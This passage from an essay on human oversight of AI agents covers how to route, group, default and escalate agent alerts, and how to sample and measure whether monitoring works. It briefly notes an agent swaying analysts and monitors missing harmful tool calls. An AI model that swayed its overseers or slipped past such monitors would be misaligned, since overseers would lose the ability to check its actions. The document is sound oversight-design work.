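Not every irreversible action justifies interrupting the overseer. A request to delete the old sales records can wait in the queue while the scaffold holds the deletion. A reversible problem can be more urgent. Anyone can switch off an idle rented machine, but it wastes money every minute until they do.

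An event that fits two rows should go to the more urgent one, unless this happens so often that the interruptions become routine. If nobody can name the action an alert requires, it belongs in the record or the digest. Google applies nearly the same test before paging an engineer.

Several products have part of this arrangement:

- Codex puts an automation's findings in an inbox and archives the task when there is nothing to report, much like a digest and a record.
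- AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* presents an application whose agents return to the user when they have finished or are stuck, and not before.
- OpenAgents (2026) describes an inbox where each notification has a low, normal or high priority and can link to the conversation it came from. If the agent chooses the priority, the operator is relying on another self-report.

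Claude Code's phone notifications are harder to sort. Anthropic provides one switch for messages that Claude decides to send and another for permission prompts and questions, but no settings for individual kinds of event. So an operator cannot have deletion requests sent to her phone while questions about chart colours stay in the queue. On the desktop, she could attach a script to sort them, but agent view sends its notifications only while it is open.

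### What an alert should contain

Suppose an agent publishes a new version of a shop's checkout page at 13:50, and by 14:05 no orders have come in. "Claude needs your attention" would leave the operator to find all this out for herself. A useful alert could read:

> Should the checkout page go back to the old version or keep the new one? If nobody answers by 14:15, the old version will return. No orders have come in since the page changed at 13:50, when about 20 would be normal. Restoring the old version would also bring back yesterday's prices.

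Below the text, she would have a button for each choice and a link to the order log. The text starts with the run and the decision because a locked phone shows only the opening words. The deadline, the evidence and the result of doing nothing follow. This layout is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The agent's recommendation should stay behind a link because an agent easily swayed the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

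Requiring a little extra effort before people approve high-stakes requests may be useful. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to build in "strategic points of friction" that make people stop and think. Agent view now has one, whether or not Anthropic intended it. In September Anthropic let operators answer a permission prompt by typing in the preview panel, but now they have to open the session. This shows them the full conversation, but it also delays harmless requests. Nobody has published a test of whether the change makes people refuse dangerous commands more often.

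### Grouping related alerts

When a cloud service fails, the operator should receive one alert that lists the affected runs. A simple rule, carried over from control rooms, is to group alerts about the same service and error that arrive within ten minutes.

Software should also remove duplicates, as Anthropic advises for the event inboxes of always-on agents. A duplicate is a second copy of the same event, so deleting it loses nothing. Grouped alerts are separate events that probably have one cause, but some may have a different one. If six agents lose their connection, five may recover when the service returns while the sixth has an expired password. The software should check every run in the group before it closes the alert.

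Approval requests need more care. A single "allow all" button is reasonable for ten requests to read files in one folder, but not for ten commands that merely look alike.

### When nobody answers

Every alert that requires a decision needs a default, chosen before the alert is sent. The best default is usually the option that is easiest to undo (reasoned).

| Unanswered alert | Default |
|---|---|
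| Permission for an irreversible action | Hold the action and continue with unrelated work |
| A choice between two reversible approaches | Take the one that is easier to undo and report it in the digest |
| A spending limit reached | Save the work and switch off the rented machine |
| A harmful change already live | Restore the last working version |
| A run in "Unknown" that can email customers | Cancel its access to email |

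An agent should never treat silence as permission for an irreversible action. Anthropic follows a similar principle in Remote Control, where permission prompts and Claude's questions stay open until somebody answers. By default, Claude Code closes other dialogs after five minutes and continues as if the person had chosen to do nothing.

Choosing defaults also shows which alerts are unnecessary. The sensible default for the expiring product list is to download it, which is harmless and takes two minutes. The software should download the list at 15:10 and note it in the digest instead of sending an alert.

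The software may send an alert that reaches no one. Anthropic warns that an iPhone's Focus mode can suppress or delay notifications and that Android's battery saving can delay them. The operator should therefore have to acknowledge any alert meant to interrupt them, and response time should be counted from when the software sends it.

For the checkout page, the alert goes to the operator at 14:05. If she has not acknowledged it by 14:10, a second person receives it. If neither has decided by 14:15, the old page returns. The idea of a backup person comes from on-call teams. The times are invented for this example, and real ones should depend on how fast the harm grows.

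The second person needs the original alert, a note of anything already tried, the time when the default takes effect and the authority to act. The first person should remain responsible until the second accepts, so that neither assumes the other is handling the alert. After that, only one of them should give the agent instructions. Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. Rotation would also keep backup overseers in practice.

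A developer who works alone has no backup, so the default is her only protection while she is away. She should leave a run unattended only if every default it might need is acceptable.

### A working day with six agents

In this invented example, six agents make 3,600 tool calls between 09:00 and 17:00. A monitor flags 2% of them, which gives 72 alerts, or nine an hour.

If the alerts went straight to the operator, one would arrive every six minutes and 40 seconds on average. At three minutes each, they would take up 216 minutes, almost half her day. The gaps between them would be too short for her to get back to focused work.

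| Destination | Alerts | Typical event | Time to deal with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest at 13:00 and 17:00 | 60 | Agent deleted its own temporary files | 15 minutes (15 seconds each) |
| Queue, every two hours | 8 | Agent asks to delete old sales records | 24 minutes (3 minutes each) |
| Immediate interruption | 4 | Orders stop after a page change | 12 minutes (3 minutes each) |

Sorting reduces the handling time from 216 minutes to 51. Adding ten minutes of recovery after each of the four interruptions and four queue checks brings the total to 131 minutes, but she can plan for most of that time. The 12 alerts that need a decision also fall just within her allowance of about 13.

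The monitor will sometimes sort an alert wrongly. At 11:20 one agent edits a file of discounts. The monitor classes the file as a draft that anyone can change back, so the alert goes to the digest. But the agent has halved every price, and the shop publishes the file automatically at noon. By the time the operator opens the digest at 13:00, the shop has taken about 80 orders at half price. If she skims past the line, the shop will keep taking orders at that price until somebody checks the accounts. Without sorting, she would have received the alert at 11:20, although she might have dismissed it along with the rest.

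Sampling gives the shop another chance to catch the mistake. The software selects each alert with a one-in-five probability as it enters the digest, and a colleague reviews the selected alerts in full within half an hour. This means about 12 reviews a day, or 36 minutes of the colleague's time. If the discount alert is selected, the colleague sees it by 11:50, ten minutes before publication.

There is an 80% chance that the error is not among the items the reviewer checks. If it is, the reviewer may still miss it, as participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, the chance of catching the error in time is about 11%.

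Sampling works much better against a sorting rule that keeps making the same mistake. If the rule misfiles one event like this every day, then within 14 working days the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer has about an 80% chance of recognising one. The team can then correct the rule and check everything else it sent to the digest for unnoticed damage.

The sample could include a larger share of the risky events. Suppose the monitor identifies ten of the 60 alerts as involving files that other systems read. Reviewing eight of those ten and four of the other 50 takes the same 36 minutes and raises the chance of sampling a mistake among the ten from 20% to 80%. For a mistake among the other 50, the chance falls from 20% to 8%. The discount file would have been in that larger group, because the monitor misclassified it as a draft. Part of the sample should therefore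 still be drawn at random from all 60 alerts.

None of this covers the 3,528 calls that the monitor did not flag. If one of them was harmful, a random sample of 12 would have about a 1 in 300 chance of including it. Planted test cases are a more practical way to find out what the monitor misses.

### Measuring whether the oversight works

These measures cover the goals of the dashboard and the escalation rules. They come from research on alarms and supervisory control, and nobody has tested them together as a way to evaluate agent oversight.

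| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a stall | From the last real progress to the operator's first response | An average can hide a few stalls that lasted all night |
| Time to a correct intervention | From the start of the problem to the change that fixed it | Leaving out problems that nobody fixed makes it look short |
| Share of alerts acted on | Alerts that led to more than a dismissal, divided by all alerts of that kind | It can rise because the monitor is missing more |
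| Missed harmful events | Harmful events that raised no alert, went to the wrong place or got past the operator | A team that never looks will find none |
| Planted test cases | Share of planted problems that somebody stopped | People may learn to recognise the tests |
| Operator workload | Minutes spent on supervision, including recovery, and a rating of effort | It falls if she stops checking |

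A team has to look at workload, planted cases and missed events together, because switching the monitor off would immediately reduce workload, and only the other two measures would show that problems were going unnoticed.

A team also needs to plant enough cases to measure how often operators stop them. If operators stop about 80% of them, the team needs roughly 60 cases to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. With one case a day for each of six operators, that takes about two weeks.

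Before new rules go live, a team can run them on last month's recorded events (reasoned). This shows how many alerts each destination would have received and where the rules would have sent the events that later caused trouble.

The number of approvals is a tempting substitute for all this because it is easy to count. This example compares two hypothetical teams that each receive four planted harmful requests among their real ones.

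| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 72 | 12 |
| Approvals | 71 | 9 |
| Planted harmful requests refused | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Team A has almost eight times as much oversight as Team B if oversight is measured by the number of approvals, but it let through three harmful actions, compared with one for Team B.

The number of permission requests can change even if people read them just as carefully. It rises if an agent splits one job into five commands that each need permission, and it falls when a user exempts a harmless command. A company that wants to report a single figure would do better to use the share of planted harmful actions that its operators stopped, along with the number of tests.
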